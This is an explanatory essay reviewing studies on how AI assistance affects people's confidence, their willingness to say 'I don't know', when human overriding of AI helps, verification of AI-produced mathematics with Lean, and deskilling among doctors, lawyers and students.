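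Participants with ChatGPT scored about three points higher than a sample of over 3,000 people who tried the same problems without AI in a study published in 2021. However, people weren't randomly assigned to use AI. The two samples took the test years apart and may have differed in ability or effort, so the gain from AI could be larger or smaller than three points. These differences don't affect the overestimate itself, which was measured against participants' own scores. But people often overrate themselves without any help, so the claim that AI caused the overestimate depends on the comparison between the two samples.

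Participants seem to have judged their joint work with ChatGPT by their opinion of ChatGPT, and paid little attention to how the problems had gone. Before the test, they expected to get 11.6 problems right without AI and 16.0 with it, and they expected the AI alone to get 16.5. Their forecast for unaided work was fairly modest, given that the earlier sample had averaged about 10. After working through all 20 problems, they estimated their joint score at the level they had expected of the AI alone.

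Fernandes and colleagues cite other research with similar results, in which people overestimated the benefit of AI help even when the "AI" was a sham. In their own study, participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident in their answers but less accurate in estimating their own scores.

In tests without AI, low scorers tend to overestimate themselves while high scorers slightly underestimate themselves, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, even the 22 best participants overestimated themselves. They got 16 problems right but thought they had got nearly 18. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to both samples and found the effect in the earlier one but not among the people who used AI.

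In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small extra online sample, and used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that a little thought can correct. Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

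In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with AI got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31% right when it was wrong. They consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

At the end, participants gave one rating of their confidence in all their answers, so those with AI were rating joint work. Confidence averaged 77% with AI and 65% without. Higher accuracy justified part of that gap. The AI was wrong about half the time, so people who had it got only about 51% of puzzles right, roughly 5 points more than people without it. The gap in confidence was nearly 12 points, more than twice the gap in accuracy.

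In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every answer. Their confidence averaged 82% on puzzles where they could consult the AI, compared with 78% on one puzzle where they could not. It was about the same whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since an answer given with ten points more confidence had 22% higher odds of being right.

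Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Across their three experiments, when participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, but the experiments recorded what participants answered, not how they reached the answer, so some may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

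The third experiment gives better evidence that people were not scrutinizing the AI's answers. Half of the participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% for the other participants. So at least some people could have caught more of the AI's mistakes than they normally did. Because the same participants received both money and feedback, we can't tell which made the difference. Feedback may have worked partly by revealing that this particular AI was often wrong.

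### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people with AI become less willing to abstain from answering. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Shaw and Nave counted answers as right or wrong and did not measure willingness to abstain.

Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. Participants could abstain by leaving a question blank or writing that they didn't know. A hesitant guess counted as an answer.

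In the first experiment, participants who wanted advice asked the model live. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the later experiments used answers recorded from the first. Advice was optional until the fourth numbered experiment, where it appeared beside every question. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining.

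| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Abstained without AI | Abstained with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
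| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 4, without payment, AI raised the number of wrong answers from about 38 in every hundred to about 92. About 34 of the extra wrong answers replaced abstentions, and the other 20 replaced right answers. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that some participants gave up answers they knew or could have worked out.

The 7% who were right in that group may have relied little on their own knowledge. One of the 18 recorded answers was that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, which the study's answer key counts as correct. Someone who copied all 18 would therefore have been right about 6% of the time.

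Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Participants rated how sure they were of each answer after seeing any advice, so the ratings from people with AI again measured confidence in joint work. When there was no payment, people without AI had an average confidence of 30 out of 100 and got 28% of answers right, while people with AI averaged 76 and got 10% right. People without AI were therefore about as confident as they were accurate, and people with AI were overconfident by more than 60 points.

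That comparison is a little rough, because participants also rated their confidence when they abstained, and it is unclear what confidence in "I don't know" means. Those ratings cannot explain the rise, because even if they had all been zero, confidence in actual answers without AI would have averaged only about 36. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, since people without AI abstained less in this experiment than in any other. The fall in abstention from 36% to 6% and the rise in confidence from 30 to 76 come from different groups of people.

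Payment did not reliably change how often people abstained in experiment 2, which explained the rule only once. In experiments 3 and 4, which showed a reminder beside every question, payment raised abstention among people with AI by about six points. It also led people to ask for advice on fewer questions in experiments 2 and 3, and increased the share of right answers among people with AI in all three experiments.

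Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but found no sign that it did. Their test compared changes in percentage points. As a ratio, the effect was larger for people with AI, because their abstention rate started near zero. In experiment 3, payment more than quadrupled their rate and raised the rate of people without AI by about a quarter. The stakes were tiny, though, since under the payment rule the average participant in experiment 4 would have lost about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it.

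The payment groups are the fairest test of whether people abstain when they should. If wrong answers aren't penalised, people do at least as well by writing down any suggestion as by leaving a blank, and the same is true of a language model guessing on a test. But people in the payment groups lost as much for a wrong answer as they gained for a right one, so answering was worthwhile only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. Those with AI had a much lower chance than that, yet they answered over 90% of the questions.

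One explanation, which Marcoccia and colleagues favour, is that AI lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to answer. Another is that the threshold stays the same but people become more confident that the answer is right. In the paid group of experiment 2, average confidence with AI was 73.5, far above the 50% at which answering becomes worthwhile. If people really were that confident, they had no reason to abstain, and their mistake was believing the AI. The second explanation seems to need fewer assumptions, but average confidence can't show which is right. That would require checking whether people with AI answer at confidence levels at which people without it abstain.

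### Whether deferring was reasonable

These participants may have behaved sensibly. Chatbots usually answer simple factual questions correctly, so someone who follows their answers will do better over time than someone who abstains whenever their own memory fails. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

Marcoccia and colleagues anticipated this objection and picked questions on which the AI was nearly always wrong. They argue that the drop in abstention therefore cannot reflect sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

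Their design shows that deferring to the AI did harm. Whether it was unreasonable depends on what participants could have known. They did not know which model they were using or that the researchers had chosen the questions to make it fail, and with only six questions they had little chance to find out. If a participant had found other chatbots to be right nine times in ten and was 60% sure that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* played in red and white, dropping that answer when the AI said yellow would have followed the reliance rule.

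The participants did have some warning signs. Advice that conflicts with a person's own view normally makes them less sure. Many participants must have seen suggestions that clashed with what they remembered, yet average confidence rose. Paying people also led them to follow the advice less and get more answers right, even though it gave them no new information about the AI. So some of them had doubts they ignored when no money was at stake.

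The harm also depended on the choice of model. In 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got Monica's vehicle wrong, but they often answered the other questions correctly. Copying the AI would have raised many participants' scores if the researchers had used one of these models.

The experiments show what people do when a plausible but wrong answer is available. They don't show how often that happens in ordinary use, or how much accuracy people lose by it. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether the drop in abstaining is as large when AI is usually right. If it is, the change would often be an improvement, because many of people's answers would be correct. People would do worse on obscure questions, where the AI guesses and they would once have said "I don't know".

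Shaw and Nave's puzzle study shows a milder version of the same problem. Their AI was wrong about half the time, yet participants who had it scored slightly higher overall than those who didn't. Someone who always followed it would have been right on about 50% of puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone, so deferring would not have lowered accuracy on average. But participants could not tell which answers to reject, and their confidence was little help because it was about equal for good and bad advice.

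### Confidence in checking

None of these experiments measured how well people thought they could check the AI's work. Lee and colleagues included this question when they surveyed 319 knowledge workers. Workers reported more critical thinking when they were more confident that they could check the AI's work, and also when they were more confident that they could do the work without AI.

The survey cannot show whether self-confidence protects people from accepting bad answers, because it did not measure whether anyone caught a mistake. People who check a lot may become confident through practice, and confident people may remember themselves as more critical than they were. Li and colleagues' results also raise the possibility that contact with a confident AI increased people's confidence in their unaided work. If so, that confidence would make them more willing to reject the AI's answer without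 making them better at telling when to do so.

*When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, a later survey of 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye, found a less direct connection. Neither students' opinion of their own thinking ability nor their confidence in working with AI predicted critical thinking directly. Both were related to how much practical experience students had with AI, and that experience was linked to critical thinking only through whether they divided the work with the tool and actively reworked its output. The survey measured critical thinking with a single yes-or-no question about whether students had done any, so it could easily have missed a modest direct effect.

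The two surveys had different respondents and methods, and neither can separate cause from effect. If the students' results are right, though, how people use a draft matters more than how confident they feel, and confidence does not protect those who paste it in unchanged.

### Less self-confidence, or too much confidence in joint answers

The experiments give little evidence that AI generally lowers people's confidence in themselves. Chong and colleagues saw self-confidence fall only as participants learned that their joint decisions with the AI were going wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiment, most people started out less confident than the AI, so they became more confident in their unaided answers as their confidence moved towards the AI's.

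There is better evidence for unearned confidence in answers that people produce with AI. The strongest comes from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, because participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and the AI's advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues found a much larger effect under conditions designed to produce one. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study overestimated the scores they achieved with AI on a real exam, but the comparison group came from an earlier study, so it is unclear how much of the overestimate was due to AI.

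Lee and Moray's comparison shows why people can give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one without losing confidence in themselves. The person who was 60% sure of red and white might be just as sure after seeing the AI's answer, and switch only because they trust the AI more than themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about confidence after people had seen the advice, so their data cannot show whether people had lost confidence in themselves or just thought highly of the AI.

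Confidence in work done with AI may also carry over to work done alone. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things themselves. A common explanation is that people who share a task lose track of which knowledge is theirs and which is their partner's. If the same happens with chatbots, someone could finish a session too confident in both the joint answers and their own ability. Testing this would take an experiment like Li and colleagues', with unaided confidence measured before and after people work with the AI, plus a group that never sees an AI.

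It would also have to run for longer. Li and colleagues expected their experiment to take half an hour, and Fernandes and colleagues' took 42 minutes on average. That is long enough to change how sure people feel but too short for them to lose skill. None of these experiments put anyone in the position of a doctor who begins to doubt her own reading of scans after months of working with a program she knows is as accurate as she is.

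## What human checking adds as AI accuracy rises

A doctor who works with a program as accurate as she is can still catch some of its mistakes. As the program improves, it makes fewer mistakes for her to catch and gives more right answers that she might wrongly overrule. Past a certain accuracy, her overrides do more harm than good.

### When overriding helps

Consider a question with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. An AI answers correctly a share a of the time. A person checks every answer, and overrides a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. With only two options, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, so

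joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The first term counts the right answers that the person leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong answers that they correct. The total is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if (1 − a)h is greater than af, which means

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each wrong one. It is 4 at 80% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. To improve on an AI that is 95% accurate, a person must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a correct one.

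The table follows an imaginary person who overrides half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones.

| AI accuracy | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 answers | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 82% |
| 95% | 25 | 95 | 88% |
| 99% | 5 | 99 | 89.6% |

This person tells right answers from wrong ones equally well in every row. Their overrides stop helping once the AI is more than 83% accurate, because the AI then makes too few mistakes for the person to correct more answers than they spoil. The table is only an illustration, since real people would not keep overriding a tenth of the right answers once they learned how good the AI was.

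Someone who judges right and wrong answers equally well helps only if their judgements are more accurate than the AI's, and many people's are not. In the experiment on reasoning traces, participants who read the full trace rejected 46% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. A person who overrode an AI's answers to two-option questions at those rates would improve on the AI only if it was less than about 65% accurate.

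The requirement is stricter when a question has more than two options, because the person may replace one wrong answer with another. If only 60% of their replacements for wrong answers are right, the ratio they need when the AI is 95% accurate rises from 19 to about 32.

People can also do better by overriding the AI less often. Someone who steps in only with firm evidence might override 20% of the wrong answers and 0.5% of the right ones. They would catch far fewer mistakes than the person in the table, but would raise accuracy from 95% to 95.5%. If the AI were 99% accurate, they would lower accuracy slightly, to 98.7%. Looking the answer up in a reliable source is better still. It takes time, but it helps at any level of AI accuracy because it changes almost no right answers to wrong ones.

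### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI each did alone and how well they did together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the typical spread of scores, which gives a measure called Hedges' g.

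People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 but still beat people working alone.

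Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the researchers used the same kind of interface and participants.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird pictures, the AI alone was 73% accurate and people using it were 90% accurate, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes per hundred pictures, and more if they introduced any of their own. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. The override rule supports this, since a person who can recognise the right answer will override more wrong answers and fewer right ones. But the experiments didn't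 vary people's ability on the same task, so other differences between the tasks could have contributed.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because the standard is the higher of two scores measured with some error, which tends to be a little too high. This bias is largest when the two scores are close, so it explains less of the losses where the AI was well ahead.

Most of these experiments used older AI systems that did not generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The uncertainty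 ranges for the 2024 and 2026 losses overlap, so the larger loss in 2026 is not good evidence that people have become worse partners for AI.

AI agents selected the papers for the 2026 analysis and extracted their results. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. A second AI model rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors, but different models can miss the same errors.

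Both analyses give some reason to think that how people and AI divide the work matters. In the 2024 analysis, the loss was confined to tasks where people chose among set options. Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been chance. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That result is exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features, and because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

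### How a less accurate partner can help

Researchers speak of complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. This is possible even if one is clearly weaker, as long as they make different mistakes.

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a person gets 750. If their errors are independent, the person is right on 75 of the 100 questions that the AI gets wrong. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 975 right. But if the person gets those 100 wrong too, choosing between their answers can't bring the total above 900.

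When a person and an AI make different mistakes, human checking can improve accuracy, but it won't necessarily do so. If their errors are independent and each question has two options, they disagree on 300 of the 1,000 questions, and the AI is right on 225 of these. Someone who knows nothing more should side with the AI every time. To do better, they need a clue about which is right in each case, and confidence can provide one.

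A person and an AI can combine their judgements by multiplying odds if both are well calibrated, their errors are independent and neither option is likelier at the outset. Suppose an AI is 60% sure that a scan is clear, which is odds of 3 to 2, and a doctor is 80% sure that it shows a tumour, which is odds of 4 to 1. The combined odds of a tumour are 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. If the AI is instead 90% sure that the scan is clear, the combined odds favour a clear scan by 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. The doctor's judgement doesn't change the answer in this second case, but the drop from 90% to 69% is a good reason to take another scan.

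*Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) used a statistical model to combine people's and machines' classifications of images. The paper showed that a less accurate partner still improves the result if the gap in accuracy is small enough. The gap can be larger when the two partners' confidence is less closely correlated. Because a statistical model combined the judgements, the result shows that people's judgements contain useful information, but not that people use this information well when they make the final decision themselves.

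Complementarity also depends on people continuing to make their own judgements. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI recommendations about job applicants and randomly varied the AI's quality. Recruiters with the better AI put less effort into reading the applications and assessed them less accurately than recruiters with the weaker AI.

This resembles automation complacency, and it means the share of wrong answers a person overrides can fall as AI accuracy rises. If the person in the table grew careless and caught only a tenth of the mistakes, their overrides would be no better than random. Dell'Acqua's result alone isn't enough reason for a firm to choose the weaker AI, because the firm would also need to know how well the better one did without the recruiters.

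### The case for deferring to the better judge

If an AI is more accurate than a doctor on a certain kind of scan, and she can't tell which scans the AI gets wrong, each override makes a wrong diagnosis more likely. Her feeling that the AI has misread a scan is itself a judgement about that scan, and her judgements are less accurate than the AI's. With a 95% accurate program, giving the person in the table the final say would lead to 70 more mistakes per 1,000 scans than using the program alone, and patients would bear the consequences.

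The experiments support this argument. When the AI performed better than people, those who had the final say made the result worse on average. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing them explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Human work is also an imperfect standard. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the AI company Axiom Math reported in November 2026 that it had found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers on a famous theorem about symmetry. It found them while translating the proof into code that a computer can check. If expert readers had missed these errors for years, human approval is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

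Someone who accepts this argument can still want people to set the goals and take responsibility for the outcome. The argument is only about whose answer to use, and it applies only where the AI is the better judge.

### When deferring goes wrong

Like the reliance rule, the override rule can mislead people who apply it to an AI's average accuracy. Suppose a program is right on 99% of ordinary scans and 59% of unusual ones, which make up a tenth of the total, so its overall accuracy is 95%. If the person in the table overrides it on both kinds of scan, joint accuracy is 88%. If they override it only on unusual scans, joint accuracy is about 96.5%.

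A doctor may know that a patient has a rare implant or that the scanner was faulty. Such knowledge can help people recognise unusual cases, which those who favour deferring to the AI may doubt they will do. Information that the AI lacks is a much better reason to override it than a general sense of unease.

When people all defer to one AI, they also make the same mistakes. If two doctors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the second will be right on 90% of the scans that the first gets wrong. If both follow the same program, the second opinion repeats the first. There may be fewer mistakes overall, but people are less likely to discover them through disagreement. One advantage is that if somebody finds a shared fault, the developer can correct it everywhere at once.

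Some mistakes are also much worse than others, but accuracy counts them equally. Suppose that when a program calls a scan clear, it is right 99% of the time. If only accuracy mattered, a doctor should overrule it only if she is more than 99 times as likely to object to a missed tumour as to a truly clear scan. But objecting to a clear scan may lead only to a second scan. If missing a tumour is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary second scan, the required ratio falls to about 2. A doctor who objects to half of the missed tumours and a tenth of the clear scans has a ratio of 5, so her objections do more good than harm.

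That argument doesn't always require a human checker, because a developer can set the program to send doubtful scans for a second look. The argument is stronger when the stakes vary from case to case in ways that nobody has told the AI about.

The most general problem with complete deference is that an AI's accuracy can change without anyone noticing. The rule for overriding the AI depends on knowing its accuracy, which people can learn only by comparing its answers with the truth.

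Even someone whose overrides would do harm can help detect a fall in the AI's accuracy. The person in the table objects to 12% of answers when the AI is 95% accurate (half of the 5% that are wrong and a tenth of the 95% that are right). If accuracy falls to 80%, they object to 18%. Over 1,000 answers, objections would rise from about 120 to about 180, far more than chance would normally produce. An organisation could record the objections, keep the AI's answers in the meantime, and investigate when the number climbs.

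This works only if people keep forming their own judgements and keep the skill to do so. If they grow careless, the number of objections may stay the same while accuracy falls. Checking a random sample of answers against a reliable source, where one exists, is a better test.

The case for deference therefore shows that people who know no more than the AI shouldn't routinely override it, but it doesn't justify going without human checks. When an AI is highly accurate, much of the value of human checking comes from people knowing something the AI doesn't and noticing when it has stopped being accurate.

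### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Checking also takes time, and AI can now produce some kinds of expert work much faster than experts can check it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 unsolved mathematical problems, all produced with an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, whereas mathematicians typically need months or years to review a major proof.

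Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. A small program at its core accepts a step only if it follows from the basic axioms. Lean should therefore reject almost every invalid proof and almost no valid one, so it is useful however accurate the AI is. Programmers have written versions of this core in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, so the versions complement each other.

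But Lean can check a proof only after a person or an AI has translated it into code. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that OpenAI counted 300 main results formalised in Lean out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Human readers still have to check the rest. At a week each, the other 419 manuscripts in OpenAI's count would take one specialist about eight years, and a week is optimistic for papers that can run to 199 pages.

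Readers soon found problems, and the day after publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the error rate was still unknown because specialists had not had time to examine most of the others.

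The results also depend on one another. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. A mistake in either could invalidate all the work built on it.

Even a proof that passes Lean's check may not prove what people think it does. Lean verifies that the conclusion follows, but someone still has to confirm that the conclusion written in code matches the original mathematical claim. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. The formal statement of one major result, about the function that governs the spacing of prime numbers, is easier to check because it is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

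In September, OpenAI published a proof about the equations of fluid flow together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who trusted the paper because of the Lean check would have been relying on a check of something other than the written proof.

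By the end of November, nobody had announced that the whole collection was verified. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published on 29 November, still gave the formalised share as 42%. It also reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The backlog may shrink quickly, because AI has become much better at translating proofs into Lean. Anthropic took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and said in November that it could do it in 30 hours.

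Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Readers who see only the successes a company selects can't tell how often the model produces a convincing proof that is wrong, which makes it harder to judge how far to trust the unchecked results.

Some mathematicians are already using results they can't fully assess. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the release's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. The proof had not yet passed review, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it.

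People can confirm an AI's result without understanding how it was reached. In November, five physicists approved another OpenAI proof, about the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces, after checking that its Lean version matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) argues that understanding is also valuable because mathematicians who grasped the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 results could use those ideas to do other things. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, except for anyone content to let AI understand and apply the ideas too.

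## Skill and self-trust over months and years of AI use

People can check an AI's work only while they keep the skill to do it. Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through reliance on a tool, may take months or years. To detect it, researchers have to test people without the AI after a long period of use. To show that the AI caused it, they also have to test similar people who never had the AI, and few studies do both.

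### Doctors who search for growths with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems now help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who had an average of 28 years of experience. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial, and an automatic switch then turned it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 points with an uncertainty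 range of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Detection was 25.3% on days with AI. This was 3 points higher than on days without it, so AI appeared to help, but both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working without it.

The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors may have been more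 tired or had less time for each patient. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

Budzyń and colleagues found that the fall in detection rates remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest falls, which could mean their early rates were partly luck.

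The results on AI days are inconclusive. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited in the paper, found that AI raised detection by about 8 points. If the doctors and patients had been the same as before, detection with AI should have been above the earlier 28.4%, but it was 3 points below. Busier clinics, different patients, less careful doctors or chance could each explain the shortfall.

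Two other studies found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often, across 5,013 examinations, the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

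| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse without AI than they had been at the start. But the last phase came, on average, well over a year after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors may never have relied much on AI, since it hadn't improved their detection while they had it.

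Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This explanation fits less well with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a study of a clinic with AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the study covered only one clinic and no beginners, and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI.

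These results conflict, so it is still unclear whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at finding adenomas. I would treat the Polish figures as a warning that justifies a randomised trial, not as an estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

None of the three studies asked doctors how good they thought they were without AI. If their detection did fall, they might not have noticed. The 648 unaided examinations in the second Polish period average about 34 per doctor. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the original rate and about eight at the lower rate. Nobody tells the doctor about the other two, so their confidence in their unaided work could stay the same while their skill declined.

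### Learning a profession with AI

AI may keep beginners from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human skill, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) call this "never-skilling", a term from a paper on medical education.

The review describes a field experiment by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. The researchers randomly assigned access to an AI drafting assistant, which improved drafts, especially those by junior lawyers. After three months, the lawyers marked corrections on a document without AI. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better than those who had not, but juniors showed no gain on average. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to be the registration of the same trial, specifies that raters would score the work without knowing who had used AI.

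Random assignment makes this better evidence about cause than the colonoscopy studies. It also shows that how much AI helps with today's work can be a poor guide to how much people learn, since the juniors gained most with the AI and least without it. One plausible reason is that senior lawyers can compare the AI's draft with a standard they already have and learn from the differences. But the juniors did not become worse than juniors who had no AI, so the result is not evidence of deskilling. It comes from a working paper on one profession, and three months is a small part of a lawyer's training.

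Other randomised experiments have had mixed results. Riva and colleagues describe one with nearly 1,000 high school students, in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised marks on practice problems by 48% but lowered marks on a later exam without AI by 17%. In a trial described in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, law students who used AI early in a task did better at a later stage, when they no longer had it. Customer-support agents kept some of their productivity gains when their AI assistant stopped working. Evidently, some people learn from the AI's answers, while others use them in place of practice they needed.

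Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, tested whether students still use a reasoning skill when a chatbot can do the task. They assigned 1,053 first-year students at a European university to one of four groups. One group played a short game that taught them to explain why one thing causes another and to state what would prove them wrong. Another had access to ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a third had both, and the fourth had neither. Everyone then spent 45 minutes writing advice on how the university's shop could sell more to former students.

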